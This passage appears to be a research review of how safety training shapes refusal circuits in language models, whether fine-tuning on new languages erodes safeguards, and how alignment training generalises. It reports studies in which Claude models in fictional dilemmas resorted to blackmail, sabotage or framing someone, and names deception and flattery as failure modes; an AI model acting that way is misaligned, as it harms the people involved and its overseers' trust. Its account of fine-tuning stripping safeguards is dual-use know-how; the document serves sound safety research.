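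The pattern is also not inevitable. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which extended the effect to later tokens and often made the model harder to misuse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed unsafe text. Between tokens 20 and 100, this measure averaged 9.0 for the staged version and 3.3 for the standard one.

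A model may also recognise harm later in a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations there. The later the marker came, the more clearly these activations separated harmful from harmless text. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer separated them much less clearly. So at least part of the problem is that the model doesn't use information it already has.

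### Can training on a new language or domain remove safeguards?

Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less safe. They found that harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of a reply most. Restricting how much fine-tuning could change those tokens made the safeguards more durable.

Training a chat model on a new language could have a similar effect, because ordinary text contains no requests that the model should refuse, so training on it doesn't reinforce refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that full training on new languages badly damaged OLMo 2's English chat and instruction-following, though refusal may be more or less durable than those abilities.

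Han and colleagues found that the output matrix drifted during training on Korean, which suggests one way the loss could happen. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If training on Korean made these few English words less likely, the model might refuse less often in English even if it still detected every harmful request. Replaying some safety conversations might prevent this.

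A reused mechanism is not necessarily fragile. A small change to a mechanism that handles every request may be hard to bypass, while a large new circuit has no effect on requests that fail to activate it. Durability depends on whether later training creates pressure to change the mechanism and whether the developer includes data that protects it.

### How far does alignment training generalise?

Safety now involves more than refusing a request in a chat. A model acting on a user's behalf can send emails or change files, and developers want it to behave well in situations they didn't foresee.

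Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied such cases at Anthropic. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with well-behaved responses | 30 million | 15% |
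| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on this test as 28 times as much data resembling the test, and better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. The content of the data evidently mattered far more than the amount, which weakens an argument that starts from token counts.

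Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on habits from pretraining where its safety training has gaps. Most of the earlier safety data was chats, whereas the dilemmas required tool use. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

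This fits the idea that safety training selects among patterns of behaviour the model already has. But the researchers measured behaviour rather than circuits, mainly in small and mid-sized Claude models, and they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

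Short training runs can do better on well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer simulated conversations. Researchers could already measure these failures, which may be why they were easier to fix than a general weakness of character.

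How widely safety training generalises is poor evidence of whether it reused existing circuits or built new ones. Training might adjust an existing mechanism but make it respond only to chats, or it might build a new one that responds to every kind of request.

### The case for and against the argument

The argument is strongest when it rests on what the model has to learn rather than on the amount of data. To learn a language, a model has to acquire words, grammar and a writing system. If it can do this while leaving its middle layers mostly usable, it should need even less new machinery to choose between replies it can already write.

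The best objection is that the middle layers change little when a model learns a new language because the language expresses content the model already represents. Safety training changes what the model does with content it has understood, and much of that decision may happen in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages matched best around layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The layers that need not change when a model learns Basque could be exactly the ones that safety training has to alter.

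This objection seems to refute the analogy but not the conclusion. The experiments on forced openings and suppressed neurons directly support the conclusion for refusal and toxic text, and the language research adds little to them. There is much less direct evidence about honesty or good conduct in unfamiliar situations, and results from Basque would be a poor substitute for it.

### Measuring safety training directly

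Researchers could replace the analogy with a measurement by training copies of the same base model in different ways. One copy would receive 5 million tokens of safety training, a second would receive 5 million tokens of Basque, and a third would receive 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. Comparing the two small runs would show the effect of the kind of training, and comparing the two Basque runs the effect of the amount. A fourth copy, trained on 5 million tokens of ordinary conversations, would show which changes come from learning to chat. They should also repeat the safety run with DPO and with reinforcement learning, because the two may change different components.

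They would then trace the circuit that makes the safety-trained copy refuse, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ as little as possible. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses closely matched harmless requests to check for excessive refusal. Running the same components with the base model's weights would show whether the circuit existed before safety training. Restoring those weights a few layers at a time would show where the model depends on the changes from safety training.

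Finally, they would train the safety-trained copy on Basque, with and without replay of safety conversations, and test it in both languages throughout. As well as refusal rates, they would need to measure whether the model gives useful answers to harmless Basque requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model appeared safe in Hausa because it couldn't write fluent Hausa.

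If the base model already contained most of the refusal circuit, safety training would have reused it. If the refusal circuit had older components at its core but worked only with the new weights, safety training would have extended an existing circuit. If the model stopped refusing during the Basque training, researchers could add the original refusal direction back to its activations. If refusals returned immediately, that would suggest the Basque training had stopped the model from activating its refusal circuit but had left the rest of the circuit intact.
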